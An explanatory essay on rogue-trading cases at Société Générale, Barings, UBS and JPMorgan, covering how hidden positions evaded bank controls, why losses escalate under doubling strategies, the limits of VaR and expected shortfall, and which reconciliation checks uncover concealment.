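| Around the end of 2007 the same book had a cash surplus of €1.3bn | The desk manager did not notice |
| Throughout 2007 he avoided taking holidays | The head of Delta One raised it four times and accepted his explanations, which repeatedly referred to his father's death |

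The October breach shows how little the bank could learn from the net limit. The risk department traced the excess to positions in three shares that Kerviel had left unhedged overnight: €16m in Deutsche Bank, €6m in Fortum and €3m in Cap Gemini. Kerviel wrote back to confirm this. A week later his hidden index position stood at €30bn, 3,000 times the reported excess. Breaches were frequent. According to the Commission bancaire, people at the bank thought the limits were set rather low, so they treated them as warnings instead of the binding caps that the rules required.

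Kerviel reported earning €25m from the bank's own trading, which ranked him only 15th among the 143 traders in his division. The figure was suspicious only in relation to the work he was supposed to be doing. When the inspectors reconstructed his arbitrage trade by trade, it accounted for about €3m. The other €22m came from unauthorized intraday and hidden positions. He asked for a bonus of €600,000 for 2007, after €60,000 the year before, and received €300,000.

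One of Eurex's questions was about a two-hour purchase of 6,000 futures on the German DAX index worth almost €1.2bn, nearly ten times the desk's limit. In December the compliance staff offered Eurex a conference call to make sure they had answered everything, but Eurex did not accept. The bank's brokerage subsidiary, which handled many of Kerviel's orders, had begun its own inquiry in November because one of its desks was growing so fast. Someone proposed contacting Société Générale, but the subsidiary's managers thought it was too early.

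The margin payments were real, as at Barings, but they were much less noticeable. From April 2007 Kerviel's main book accounted for about a quarter of the deposits his division needed for trading on Eurex, and for up to 60 percent in early November. The back office paid the margin calls for all the bank's traders in a single daily sum and was not responsible for checking how much each trader needed. A monthly breakdown of the cost went only to an executive five levels above Kerviel.

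### Why staff who followed procedure missed it

The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They defined an alert as an e-mail exchange in which control staff had noticed an anomaly. They linked 39 alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. They found that staff had failed to follow the procedures in only three cases. They give no comparable count of alerts for other traders, so the number alone doesn't prove that Kerviel stood out at the time.

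The procedures required staff to resolve discrepancies. In February 2007 the back office found a trade that the clearing firm had no record of, and accepted an e-mail from the middle office promising that the trade would be cancelled. In May staff noticed a trade that matured on a Saturday. In June accountants found that Société Générale's figures differed from those of ClickOptions by €1.1bn on one set of trades and €0.5bn on another. They accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty and did not tell their superiors, because the procedures didn't require it. Kerviel could always explain a discrepancy and cancel the trade, and staff had then done what the procedures required.

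Some alerts contained gross figures. In April 2007 accountants noticed changes of €52bn and €54bn in two of the accounts that recorded commitments, such as futures, on Kerviel's main book. They checked only that management data explained the balances. The market risk department, which sent 25 of the 74 alerts, attributed the anomalies to recurring problems with how the computer systems recorded trades.

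The bank had organized its control staff by product, and Kerviel kept switching products, so no single team could see the pattern. The Commission bancaire noted that the bank had no way to tell that many anomalies came from the same trader. It also found that control staff were not alert enough to fraud and were too busy processing trades to think critically about them. Transaction volumes had doubled in a year, and the middle office was short-staffed.

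The inspectors also suspected that Kerviel had help. His trading assistant worked for the middle office, not for the traders, and was supposed to be the first to check him. The assistant entered 13 of the fictitious trades that hid profits and 102 that reduced the apparent risk, as well as seven provisions of more than €50m each. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an e-mail with the subject "Valo JK + EUR 1,464,129,513". The inspectors put the hidden profit on that date at €1,487m, and thought the assistant could not have arrived at his figure without knowing about the fictitious trades. The criminal investigation prevented them from questioning him, so they left it to the courts to decide whether he had been an accomplice. The Commission bancaire made no finding on that, but it concluded that in this case the trading assistants had lacked the independence from traders that the rules required.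 The bank formally had the segregation of duties that Barings lacked in Singapore, but it didn't work in practice.

### What exposed him

Kerviel was caught because of the €1.5bn profit he was hiding from 2007, not because of the €49bn position. At the end of December he was concealing the profit with eight fictitious forwards (contracts like futures, but agreed privately instead of on an exchange) with a nominal value of about €40bn. The counterparty he named was ClickOptions, a Société Générale subsidiary. Accountants would compare the books of the group's companies at year-end, and the French Ministry of the Economy thought he wanted to avoid questions about the differences. In early January he had the counterparty changed to a small outside broker and supplied a forged document to support the change.

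Unlike trades within the group, trades with an outside broker counted as counterparty risk, and this broker had no agreement to provide collateral. On 7 January the risk department's system showed an exposure to the broker of €2.3bn, which was so large that staff suspected a mistake. The next day Kerviel gave an explanation that the employee handling the alert later admitted she had not understood. He cancelled the eight trades on 9 January, and the next day his assistant entered the provision of almost €1.5bn, which hid the profit in their place. The alert disappeared, and the risk department closed the case.

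But on 8 January, before the cancellation, the back office had sent a copy of its data to the accountants who calculated how much capital the bank had to hold against its risks. Their first results, on 15 January, still included the eight trades, which added about €3bn to the division's risk-weighted assets, on which that requirement depends. Although the trades had been cancelled, the accountants still needed to know how to treat them in the year-end figures. They kept asking, and several said they could not follow Kerviel's answers.

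At a meeting on 17 January, Kerviel said that the true counterparty was a large bank, which would have cut the capital requirement. On 18 January he sent a forged e-mail to support this claim. That evening a manager in his division proposed calling someone he knew at the bank. On Saturday 19 January the bank replied that it did not recognize the trades, and Kerviel admitted that he had invented them. Investigators then began to work out what he really held, and by early Sunday afternoon they had found the futures.

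## Why do small breaches grow into ruinous ones?

Both Leeson and Kerviel started with hidden positions that their banks could easily have absorbed. When a trader loses money on an authorized position, they report the loss and a manager steps in, but reporting a loss on a hidden position would also reveal the breach. If the trader quietly closes the position, the money is still missing, and they have to keep renewing the false entries that cover the gap. The only way to fix the problem without revealing it is to win the money back. Bets of the original size may take too long to do that, so the trader is tempted to make larger ones.

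The trader also has less to lose from further losses as a hidden loss grows. If a loss of £10m is enough to end a career, a loss of £100m is little worse for the trader, and the bank pays the other £90m. Leeson described the temptation in his memoir, which Brown and Steenbeek quote. In the spring of 1993 he kept increasing a losing position, and in July a rising market turned a £6m loss into a profit. He was so happy that he thought he would never go through such tension again. The following Monday he was back to using account 88888, and he wrote that "it became an addiction".

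### The mathematics of doubling

In the simplest version of this strategy, a gambler bets 1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops at the first win. Someone who loses three times and then wins has lost 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and won 8. If the money lasts until the first win, the gambler therefore earns 1, however many losses come before it.

Ten stakes add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. With a capital of 1,023, ten losses in a row ruin the gambler, and the chance of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024 per cycle. The expected profit is

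(1,023/1,024) × 1 − (1/1,024) × 1,023 = 0.

Doubling therefore exchanges many small gains for a rare loss that cancels them on average. The chance of ruin within *n* cycles is 1 − (1,023/1,024)ⁿ, or 49.5 percent after 700 cycles. Saving the winnings wouldn't change this, because the gambler needs another 1,024 to cover an eleventh stake.

About half of the gamblers who double their bets after each loss in this way would complete 700 cycles without a losing one. Brown and Steenbeek point out that a trader who doubles earns high returns with little volatility before the disaster, and so appears to have considerable skill. A bank that raises limits for its most consistent earners would reward these traders, even though their expected profit on the next cycle is still zero. Leeson's reputation had a different source, because the profits he reported came largely from false prices.

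A 99 percent value-at-risk (VaR) for one cycle shows no loss, because it leaves out the worst 1 percent of outcomes and ruin happens in only about 0.1 percent of cycles. This is true even if every stake is multiplied by 1,000. Over eleven cycles, however, the chance of ruin passes 1 percent, so the VaR includes it.

If the bank caps any single stake at 64, a gambler who loses seven times in a row is 127 down and can't place the next bet of 128. If the cycle ends there, the loss can't exceed 127. This happens once in 128 cycles on average, so the expected total over 1,024 cycles is eight such losses, or 1,016, almost the same as one loss of 1,023. But the first loss of 127 tends to come much sooner than a loss of 1,023 would, with about even odds within 88 cycles, and it leaves the bank with 896 of its original capital. The cap has to come with a stop-loss, because a gambler who may keep betting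 64 after the seventh loss can still lose everything, though more slowly.

Adding to a losing position has a similar effect, although futures prices don't behave like coin tosses. Suppose a trader buys one contract at 100, two more at 98 and four more at 96. The trader has lost 8 points across seven contracts, and a rise of little more than one point would recover everything. If the price falls by another two points, the loss grows by 14, more than the entire loss so far. In the coin example, the last two of the ten stakes account for three-quarters of the total loss, and Barings lost about the same share of its total after the end of January 1995.

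### Did Leeson double?

Brown and Steenbeek tested this in a 2001 study. They had daily prices and trading volumes for the whole of Leeson's time in Singapore, but the exchange's data did not show who had made each trade, so they looked for signs of his trading in the total volume. Leeson gained when Japanese shares rose and government bonds fell, so they used the difference between the two markets' daily returns as a measure of his gain or loss. They then checked whether it predicted the next day's volume of Nikkei futures in Singapore. A doubler would trade much more after losses but not after gains.

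Between November 1994 and the collapse of Barings, trading volume followed this pattern. For each percentage point that the markets moved against Leeson, about 4,400 more contracts changed hands the next day, above a base of roughly 25,800. Moves in his favor had no significant effect. Brown and Steenbeek concluded that "someone, probably Leeson" had been doubling.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The equation for losing days explained only about 9 percent of the variation in volume. The estimated effect of a loss was nearly as large in the comparison period, July to October 1994, although that estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The study found no sign of doubling in bond futures, where Leeson was also a very large trader.

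They also tested this more directly, using the daily positions that Lim and Tan had published for the last month before the collapse. From 26 January 1995, Leeson's net position grew as his losses grew, and he sold only modest amounts, at times when he was ahead. The relationship was significant at the 1 percent level. But the data cover only four weeks, in which both the position and the losses mostly rose, so anyone who bought steadily in a falling market for some other reason would have produced much the same result.

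Leeson gave such a reason, claiming that he was buying to push prices up. If so, he had very little effect. Between November and his departure, Nikkei futures averaged only 0.5 to 0.7 points higher in Singapore than in Osaka, with the index at around 18,000 to 20,000, and a small gap remained after he left. His positions do show that he bet more as he lost more, whatever his motive.

### Do other traders chase losses?

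Traders with nothing to hide may also take more risk after a loss. Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, studied traders at the Chicago Board of Trade who dealt for their own account or their firm's. After losing money in the morning, these traders regularly took above-average risks in the afternoon. They were also willing to buy at higher prices and sell at lower ones than before, so they were paying for the chance to recover. Other traders seem to have recognized that these trades carried no new information.

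*Prior Consequences and Subsequent Risk Taking*, a study of index options in Taiwan, found that traders took above-average risks in the afternoon after gaining in the morning, which is the opposite of loss-chasing. The pattern held for various types of market participant. Loss-chasing is therefore common but not universal, and Naja and colleagues found no increase in risk or trading frequency after losses among Hygentra's AI agents. Concealment makes loss-chasing more dangerous because it prevents managers from stepping in.

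### Limits for a trader with little more to lose

Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, asked whether VaR can restrain a trader who barely minds very large losses. Economists describe such preferences with utility, a number that expresses how much someone values an outcome. Each further loss lowers a cautious person's utility by more than the one before, but lowers this trader's by less. Armstrong and Brigo point out that this can be rational. A trader who ruins the bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, and any further loss makes little difference to the trader.

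The numerical examples in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) use a curve on which a gain of *x* has a utility of √*x* and a loss of *x* has a utility of −2√*x*. On this curve, a trader who is 100 down has a utility of −20. A fair coin toss for another 100 would leave the trader either even, with a utility of 0, or 200 down, with a utility of −28.3. The average is −14.1, which is better than −20, so the trader takes the bet. A trader who is 100 up would refuse the same bet.

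Armstrong and Brigo considered VaR and also expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1 percent. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, endorsed expected shortfall in 2012 and 2013, partly because it has better mathematical properties than VaR. The coin example shows what both measures miss:

| Per cycle | No cap | Cap of 64 |
|---|---|---|
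| Chance of a loss | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 128 |
| Size of the loss | 1,023 | 127 |
| 99% VaR | No loss | No loss |
| 99% expected shortfall | 99 | 99 |
| Average squared loss | 1,022 | 126 |

Expected shortfall at least grows with a doubler's stakes, so a limit on it would stop the doubler from scaling up forever. It fails completely when the trader can get better than fair odds for taking on rare disasters. Suppose a crash has a real chance of 1 in 10,000, but investors are so eager for protection that they pay as if the chance were 1 in 100. A trader takes a position that gains 1 if there is no crash and loses 99 if there is. The position costs nothing at those prices, because 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0. In the worst 1 percent of outcomes, the crash contributes a loss of 0.0099 and ordinary days contribute a gain of 0.0099. Expected shortfall is therefore zero, VaR shows no loss, and the trader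 can make the position a million times larger without approaching either limit.

Armstrong and Brigo prove that in the Black-Scholes model, the standard mathematical model of share prices, a trader can always find something of this kind by choosing a rare enough disaster, as long as the expected return on shares differs from that on a riskless deposit. Neither limit then reduces what the trader can achieve by the trader's own measure. The proof assumes a complete market, in which every imaginable payoff is for sale at the model's price. In a follow-up, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019), they call this their most significant assumption. Few real investors would buy protection against a crash from a bank that the crash would bankrupt, so the theorem overstates how far a trader could go. But milder versions of the trade are ordinary business. Selling options, as Leeson did,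 also brings in small regular premiums in exchange for a rare large loss.

As an alternative, they propose a limit based on the risk manager's utility, in which large losses count more than proportionally. One way to do this is to square the losses, which gives the only measure of risk in the table that separates the two strategies. Making a position 1,000 times larger multiplies this measure by a million. Someone still has to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that may never have happened, which is difficult in practice.

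Armstrong, Brigo and Tse later qualified the result. The original proof applies the limit only once, to the final outcome, whereas banks recalculate VaR at least daily. If the bank checks VaR continuously over a short enough period, and the trader can buy and sell only the asset itself, the limit amounts to a cap on position size. With a VaR limit of €1m and an index that has a daily standard deviation of 1.2 percent, the cap is €1m ÷ (0.012 × 2.33), or about €36m.

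In this model a losing trader takes the largest position allowed, so the level of the limit matters a great deal. In one numerical example, the bank's risk-averse manager would have done better to forbid trading once the limit on expected shortfall passed about 130 percent of the starting capital. If the trader may use options, the limit again stops working, because a trader who nears it can swap the position for one whose danger lies further out and so delay the consequences. For such traders, Armstrong, Brigo and Tse suggest limits based on utility, or stress tests, which calculate the loss in specified extreme scenarios.

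None of this explains the losses at Barings or Société Générale. Armstrong and Brigo's *Curbing rogue behaviour* defines a rogue trader by attitude to loss, so a trader who fits the definition may obey every rule. Leeson at Barings and Kerviel at Société Générale falsified the records their banks used to calculate risk, so a better formula would still have relied on false positions.

### Breaches that began without a loss

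Traders' desire to recover losses doesn't fully explain why hidden positions grow. Kerviel was about €1.5bn ahead at the end of 2007, yet he built his largest position within the next three weeks. He may have made some of the later purchases to recover January's losses, but he had none to recover when he began. His case resembles the Taiwanese pattern more than the one in Chicago, because he could lose all of his 2007 gains before his secret trading as a whole was in the red.

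Leeson's breaches also began before he had large losses to recover. According to Brown and Steenbeek, he put many trades through account 88888 in its first month, and the profits he shifted to other accounts in 1993 made him a star on the exchange. He started out of ambition, though much of what he did later was a response to his losses.

Controls that checked only for losses would have missed Leeson's secret trading after his account recovered in July 1993, and Kerviel's on 31 December 2007. At both points, the banks could have closed down the trading at no cost.

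## Why do managers let breaches stand?

Leeson and Kerviel hid their largest breaches, but managers also let open ones stand. In the summer of 2011, a London trading desk at the Swiss bank UBS openly exceeded its limits four times in about three weeks. One of those times, its supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit. Two months after the fourth breach, UBS discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader on the desk, had lost $2.3bn.

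The main public account of what Kweku Adoboli's managers at UBS knew is the *Final Notice* (2012), which explains why the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined the bank £29.7m. The FSA relied mostly on an investigation that UBS had commissioned at the request of the British and Swiss regulators. UBS settled early in return for a 30 percent discount on the fine, so no court tested the findings about the bank.

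### What UBS's managers saw

Adoboli worked on the desk for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose shares trade on an exchange. The desk could also bet with the bank's money. In the spring of 2011, UBS limited the desk's net position to $50m overnight and $100m during the day.

Adoboli lost the money mainly on stock index futures and hid the positions behind false or late entries. UBS's risk system let a trader record a futures trade with another part of the bank by naming the counterparty as "internal". A real internal trade appears twice, as one desk's sale and another's purchase, but the system did not require the second entry. He could therefore offset real purchases with false sales, as Kerviel had done. He also recorded false ETF trades, some with a deferred settlement date, and entered real futures trades late, which let him manipulate the profit and loss.

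The desk's revenue should have prompted questions. It earned $9m in 2010, $21m in the first quarter of 2011 and $52m in the second, which was 23 times the quarterly average for 2010. The FSA concluded that the desk's end-of-day positions could not explain its profits. Even if the desk had held its full overnight limit of $50m all quarter, it would have needed the market to more than double to earn $52m, although it could hold larger positions during the day. Managers had expected some increase because the desk had recently moved to a new division and received higher limits. But revenue grew several times faster than the limits, and none of the managers asked how. Tracey McDermott, the FSA's enforcement director, said that UBS had also failed to strengthen its controls as revenue rose.

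The four breaches took place between 23 June and 15 July. The supervisor who sent the congratulations also reminded the desk that it needed permission to exceed its limits, and he told his own superior. In another case, Adoboli asked a supervisor for permission to hold an excess overnight. In the other two, managers took no specific action and did not look closely into the causes. Managers knew about the breaches but disciplined nobody on the desk for them.

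In August, the discrepancies became much larger. On 8 August, the bank's staff told the desk's managers that late entries had caused breaks, which are items that don't match between two sets of records. The supervisor replied that Adoboli would clear them that day, and did not ask how they had arisen. On 19 August, the supervisor learned of futures trades with only one side. Adoboli said he had been too busy to record some new ETF trades and had entered internal futures in their place. His managers told him in writing that this practice was unacceptable, but they did not properly investigate whether his explanation was true.

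Adoboli also asked the finance staff who checked the desk's results to temporarily leave out some gains and losses. Banks allow such suspensions for booking errors and differences in timing. In August alone he requested suspensions worth $1.6bn, about 30 times the desk's revenue for the second quarter. Until 18 August the daily profit report did not show suspensions separately, and a junior employee accepted them without telling anyone more senior.

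Some of the bank's supervision was so badly set up that traders could escape it without deceiving anyone. When the desk changed divisions in April, it got a new supervisor in the United States, but reports on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades kept going to its former supervisor in London. The equivalent report for futures did not work until 26 August, and after that it went only to the traders themselves.

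After the losses at Société Générale, UBS reviewed its own exposure to rogue trading in July 2008 and concluded that nobody could systematically exploit its controls for long. But the reviewers found that reports on cancelled and amended trades were ineffective and that control staff did not challenge traders enough, and they suggested a separate review of the ETF business. The FSA accepted the bank's plans to fix the weaknesses. Adoboli began his concealment that December, on a much smaller scale. Two years later, a follow-up review concluded that communication and training had dealt with the lack of challenge, and that the ETF review was unnecessary because a recent audit had covered the desk.

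### How JPMorgan moved its limits

At JPMorgan Chase a few months later, managers had far more information and the bank lost far more money. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. In the first three months of 2012, its London traders tripled the portfolio's net face value from $51bn to $157bn, though the bank could lose only part of that amount. Other market participants nicknamed one trader, Bruno Iksil, "the London Whale" because his trades were so big. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2bn.

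The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed these events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). It had the bank's e-mails, recorded telephone calls and interviews with senior managers, but the main people involved in London declined to talk to its investigators.

Investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and advisory thresholds between 1 January and 30 April 2012, about four per trading day. The trades breached all five kinds of risk measure the office used. One limit capped how much the office could lose if credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, rose by a hundredth of a percentage point. By mid-April the office was over that limit by more than 1,000 percent. Its risk managers argued that the measure was out of date and said they were going to replace it.

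In January the portfolio also pushed the entire bank's VaR over its $125m limit. On the 23rd Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the limit to $140m. A week later the bank adopted a new VaR model for the Chief Investment Office. The new model cut the office's VaR from $132m to $66m without any sale of its positions. The subcommittee found that the bank had rushed the model's approval and that staff ran it partly by typing figures into spreadsheets. The traders went on adding to the positions while the model was in use, and the bank withdrew it in May.

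Another model gave a more accurate warning in late February, when it estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3bn over a year in an extreme case. The office's head of market risk dismissed the estimate as "garbage", but it turned out to be very close to the eventual loss. Although one good forecast doesn't prove that the model was reliable, managers had reason to find out why two of their measures differed so widely.

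The traders did hide part of their losses. From early 2012 they valued the positions at the favorable end of the range of market prices, when they had previously valued them near the middle. The bank later cut its first-quarter revenue by $660m to correct this, and American prosecutors charged two of those involved but dropped the case in 2017. The trades themselves, however, were in the bank's records, and the people who set the limits could see the size of the portfolio and received reports of the breaches.

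### Evading a limit and getting it moved

The index-futures desk in the earlier worked example had a VaR cap of €1m and a VaR of €2.3m, or €0.56m under a simpler model that ignored the gap between its two contracts' prices. Such a desk could get back under its cap in several ways:

| What happens | VaR that the bank sees | Limit | VaR with the gap included |
|---|---|---|---|
| The desk closes 60 percent of both trades | €0.92m | €1m | €0.92m |
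| Managers raise the limit | €2.3m | €2.5m | €2.3m |
| Managers approve the simpler model | €0.56m | €1m | €2.3m |
| The trader enters false trades that appear to close 60 percent | €0.92m | €1m | €2.3m |

Closing trades is the only way to reduce the danger to the bank. Adoboli evaded his limits with false entries, while JPMorgan's managers raised a limit and changed a model. An auditor can catch the false entries by comparing the records with the exchange's data, but would find nothing wrong with the raised limit, because someone with the proper authority approved it.

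A bank may have good reason to raise a limit for a growing business or to replace a model that overstates risk. JPMorgan's changes are suspicious mainly because they came while the portfolio was over its limits, and each made it easier to keep the positions. A bank can avoid much of this problem by making a desk return to the old limit before anyone considers a new one, and by running the old and new models side by side for a while. Either rule would have exposed JPMorgan's disagreement about risk before the positions grew.

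### The dispute over the "rogue trader"

Banks that suffer such losses usually blame a trader who used deception to get around sound rules. A London jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud by abuse of position but acquitted him of four counts of false accounting, and he received a seven-year sentence. The FSA counted the fraud in UBS's favor when it set the fine. The concealment also supports the banks' explanation, because a trader whose managers approved of his position would have had little reason to hide it.

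Jérôme Kerviel told the French courts that his superiors at Société Générale knew what he was doing and looked away as long as he made money. Adoboli said at his trial that managers had pushed him to take more risk and that colleagues on the desk knew about the hidden account he called his "umbrella". Both men had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. But Georges Gamma, who belonged to the ten-person team that investigated the Adoboli case for UBS, also thinks that a bank's inner workings matter as much as the trader's personality, according to finews.asia's *What Makes a Rogue Trader?*

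The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec had already made a more general version of this argument in *Accounting for Greed* (2000), which holds that managers at financial firms consciously tolerate some evasion of risk limits because they profit from it. When a trader earns more, the trader's supervisors and senior managers usually do too. Krawiec reports that traders typically received bonuses of 10 to 12 percent of their net profits. If a trader on 10 percent bets $20m on a fair coin toss, a win brings a bonus of $2m and a loss brings none. On average, the trader gains $1m from the bet, while the firm only breaks even before paying the bonus. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the desk's profit has the same one-sided interest in allowing the bet.

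Krawiec attributes managers' failure to notice hidden losses partly to escalation of commitment, people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action that they chose themselves. In experiments by the psychologist Barry Staw, people gave more money to a struggling division if they had originally chosen to fund it. Other studies found that people rated employees more highly if they had hired them. One of her examples is Robert Citron, the treasurer of Orange County in California, whose risky investments bankrupted the county in 1994. His high returns had spared the county tax increases and spending cuts, and its board never asked for the monthly reports that state law required. An accountant who ran against him that year and criticized his strategy lost by a landslide.

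She also argues that prevention would cost more than most commentators assume, because firms encourage the greed, appetite for risk and independence that make traders profitable. After large trading losses in 1994, Salomon Brothers tried paying staff up to half their income in shares that they could not sell for five years. It lost 20 of its 200 managing directors and later abandoned the plan. The departures are weak evidence for her argument, since people also leave a firm that has just lost a lot of money.

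Krawiec acknowledged that her theory still needed empirical testing. Much of it rests on her judgment that managers' claims of ignorance are not credible, but the inquiries at Barings and Société Générale show how much managers can fail to notice when nobody makes them check. Managers could also have gained little from tolerating the largest positions. Kerviel's €49bn position exceeded the value of Société Générale, and no bonus would justify knowingly accepting a risk of that size.

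Her account fits the record well for smaller, visible breaches. Kerviel's manager allowed him to make unauthorized bets within the day, UBS praised a profit made by exceeding the limit, and JPMorgan's executives raised a limit that was constraining trading. This tolerance may also have made concealment easier, because traders learned that profitable breaches had few consequences and supervisors got used to accepting explanations.

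The French courts eventually took a similar view of responsibility. In 2010 a Paris court sentenced Kerviel to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the whole net loss of €4.9bn. France's highest court upheld the prison sentence in 2014 but threw out the damages because the lower court had not considered whether the bank's own faults had contributed to the loss. In September 2016 the Versailles court of appeal cut the damages to €1m, holding Kerviel only partly responsible because serious failures in the bank's controls had allowed the fraud to grow.

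The ruling does not establish that Kerviel's managers knew about his breaches, although his supporters treated it as a vindication. A bank can be negligent without being an accomplice, and his criminal conviction stood. An employment tribunal went further in June 2016, finding that the bank could not claim to have been unaware and awarding him about €450,000 for unfair dismissal, but the Paris court of appeal reversed that decision in 2018. The judgments that were not overturned therefore support the charge of poor supervision much more than that of complicity.

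If firms gain from some breaches, as Krawiec argues, a rival's large loss won't lead them to adopt controls strict enough to stop those breaches. In *The Return of the Rogue*, Krawiec criticized the Basel Committee on these grounds for relying on banks to regulate themselves under its supervision, and described this as arguably the worst available option.

### Alarm fatigue

Back-office staff let many warnings pass even though they earned little or nothing from the trades. Many of them had alarm fatigue, which sets in when people receive so many alarms, nearly all of them harmless, that they begin to treat every new one as harmless too.

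The ETF desk at UBS was already known for producing many breaks, so junior operations staff expected them and neither investigated further nor told their managers. One of the false internal trades appeared on a daily list of exceptions from mid-July until Adoboli reversed it in August. A junior employee had accepted his explanation, and the operations division never told the finance staff. The division saw its job as helping traders clear breaks quickly, and some middle-office staff hoped to become traders themselves. The supervisory computer system generated many alerts and let operations staff flag any item for a supervisor, but they apparently never did so.

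An invented example shows why an employee might do this. Suppose a team handles 1,000 breaks a month and five come from fraud. Someone who accepts every explanation will be right 99.5 percent of the time. Spending half an hour checking each break with an independent party would take 500 hours a month, about three full-time jobs. If managers judge the team by how fast it clears breaks, it makes sense for the employee to accept explanations. Yet three salaries are tiny next to UBS's $2.3bn loss and the roughly £16m it spent on the outside investigation alone.

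A duty to report upward can correct this, because the employee no longer has to decide whether a trader is lying. A bank might require a report on any break above a certain size or age, however good the explanation. Société Générale's procedures often required no such report.

Reporting a breach is not enough. In its July accounts UBS found a break of 209m Swiss francs on Adoboli's desk, which was still unresolved at the 11 August deadline. Eight days later staff reported it to senior managers, and a risk committee concluded that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the break himself on 31 August, two weeks before UBS discovered the losses. The committee would have needed to hear from someone other than Adoboli to know whether he had told the truth.

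JPMorgan's warnings reached the top of the bank and its federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Senate investigators found that the regulator received reports of the VaR breach and of the sudden fall in VaR under the new model, but did not ask about them at the time. There were about four breaches a day, so each report looked much like the one before. Automated warnings can fail in the same way. In 2022, a Citigroup trader clicked past a pop-up that contained hundreds of them.

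As with the alerts about Kerviel, the investigators did not report how many similar breaks honest desks produced, so it is hard to say how clearly Adoboli's stood out at the time. His requests for suspensions are easier to judge, because $1.6bn in one month was far too much for the work the desk was supposed to do.

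## Which checks uncover hidden positions?

A trader can falsify the bank's own records, but outsiders also keep records of real trades. The exchange lists the open contracts, the trading partner has its own copy of the deal, and margin payments come out of a real bank account. Most of the checks that uncover hidden positions compare the bank's books with outside records like these. Others look for oddities that a trader can hardly avoid creating, or keep the trader away from the desk until the false entries come to light because the trader can't maintain them.

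An outside record helps only if it reaches the checker unaltered. Toshihide Iguchi, who traded US government bonds at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, hid his losses from about 1984 until 1995, when they totalled $1.1bn. He covered them by secretly selling bonds that Bankers Trust, another bank, was holding for Daiwa and its customers. Bankers Trust's statements would have shown that the bonds were gone, but Iguchi also ran the branch's custody business, so the statements came to him. He forged new ones that still listed the bonds.

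### Separate offices, confirmation and reconciliation

Segregation of duties prevents traders from controlling the records of their own trades, as Iguchi and Leeson did. If someone who doesn't trade receives the statements, the trader has to deceive that person as well. The other checks depend on this separation, although it doesn't uncover hidden positions by itself.

To confirm a trade, the back office asks the counterparty to agree to its details. This exposes fictitious trades with named counterparties, unless the bank makes exceptions. John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, persuaded his back office to make one. He entered fictitious options in pairs, one bought and one sold, at the same price. The two payments cancelled, so no money was due, and the back office agreed that it need not confirm such pairs. The option he had supposedly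 sold expired the same day, unnoticed, while the one he had supposedly bought stayed in the books for weeks as an asset that hid his losses. The pairs made no commercial sense, because an option that lasts a month is normally worth more than an otherwise identical one that expires today.

Kerviel's exceptions at Société Générale were trades that the bank would confirm only later, or that it reconciled only once a month because the counterparty belonged to the same group. FINRA's notice to American firms, *Unauthorized Proprietary Trading* (Regulatory Notice 08-18, 2008), warns that firms often waive their basic controls for trades with affiliates, and recommends reconciling those trades regularly.

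In 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which then coordinated the EU's national supervisors, consulted banks on draft guidelines that kept the front office out of resolving trades the counterparty did not recognize. Some banks replied that they could resolve problems only with the front office's help. CEBS's *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) partly accepted this objection. Control staff would remain accountable but could involve the business in their work. That is sensible for honest errors, but Société Générale's staff asked Kerviel about dozens of discrepancies and accepted his explanations. Control staff can ask the trader for help as long as they don't accept the answer as proof.

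Reconciling cash and margin can uncover hidden positions even if the bank doesn't confirm trades, because fictitious trades move no money. Suppose a desk records buying and selling €500m of the same index futures on the same exchange. If both trades are real, they cancel and the exchange demands no margin. If the sale is fictitious and the margin is 10 percent, the exchange demands €50m, and another €15m after the index falls 3 percent, although the desk's books show no loss. FINRA therefore counts a mismatch between a trader's positions and the margin calls on them as a warning sign.

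To see the mismatch, though, the bank has to know whose positions the money is for. Société Générale paid its margin calls in a single daily sum. Banks told CEBS that they could not trace margin calls to individual traders but should be able to once they had found an anomaly, and CEBS reworded the passage in response. But a hidden position may not look like an anomaly until someone has split the total by trader.

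### Gross size, cancelled trades and unexplained profits

A checker can also look for signs of false entries inside the bank's own systems. The entries have to be large enough to offset the real position, and the trader has to remove them before anyone asks the counterparty about them. Even if the trader wrote every one of these records, it is hard to make them all look normal.

A gross nominal limit can catch positions that a trader hides from a net limit with false offsetting trades. In *SG moves on from Kerviel*, Sawyer's March 2008 interview, Jean-Pierre Mustier, who ran Société Générale's investment bank, said its limits were "designed to manage the risk rather than detect a fraud". By then, the bank had begun to check gross as well as net positions in each instrument for Kerviel's business, and it was moving to daily reconciliation of trades within the group.

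Reviewing cancelled and amended trades can catch a false trade that a trader cancels or changes before it is confirmed. FINRA tells firms to look for repeated cancellations by one trader or with one counterparty, and reports that some firms don't let traders enter cancellations or corrections at all. The review is difficult because honest trades also change often. Mustier said that Société Générale made "a few hundred thousand trades a day" in equity derivatives alone, and that it might cancel thousands of transactions in a day, sometimes only to add information about the counterparty. The bank couldn't examine them all, so it had to choose filters, and he worried that staff who received too many alerts would check none of them thoroughly.

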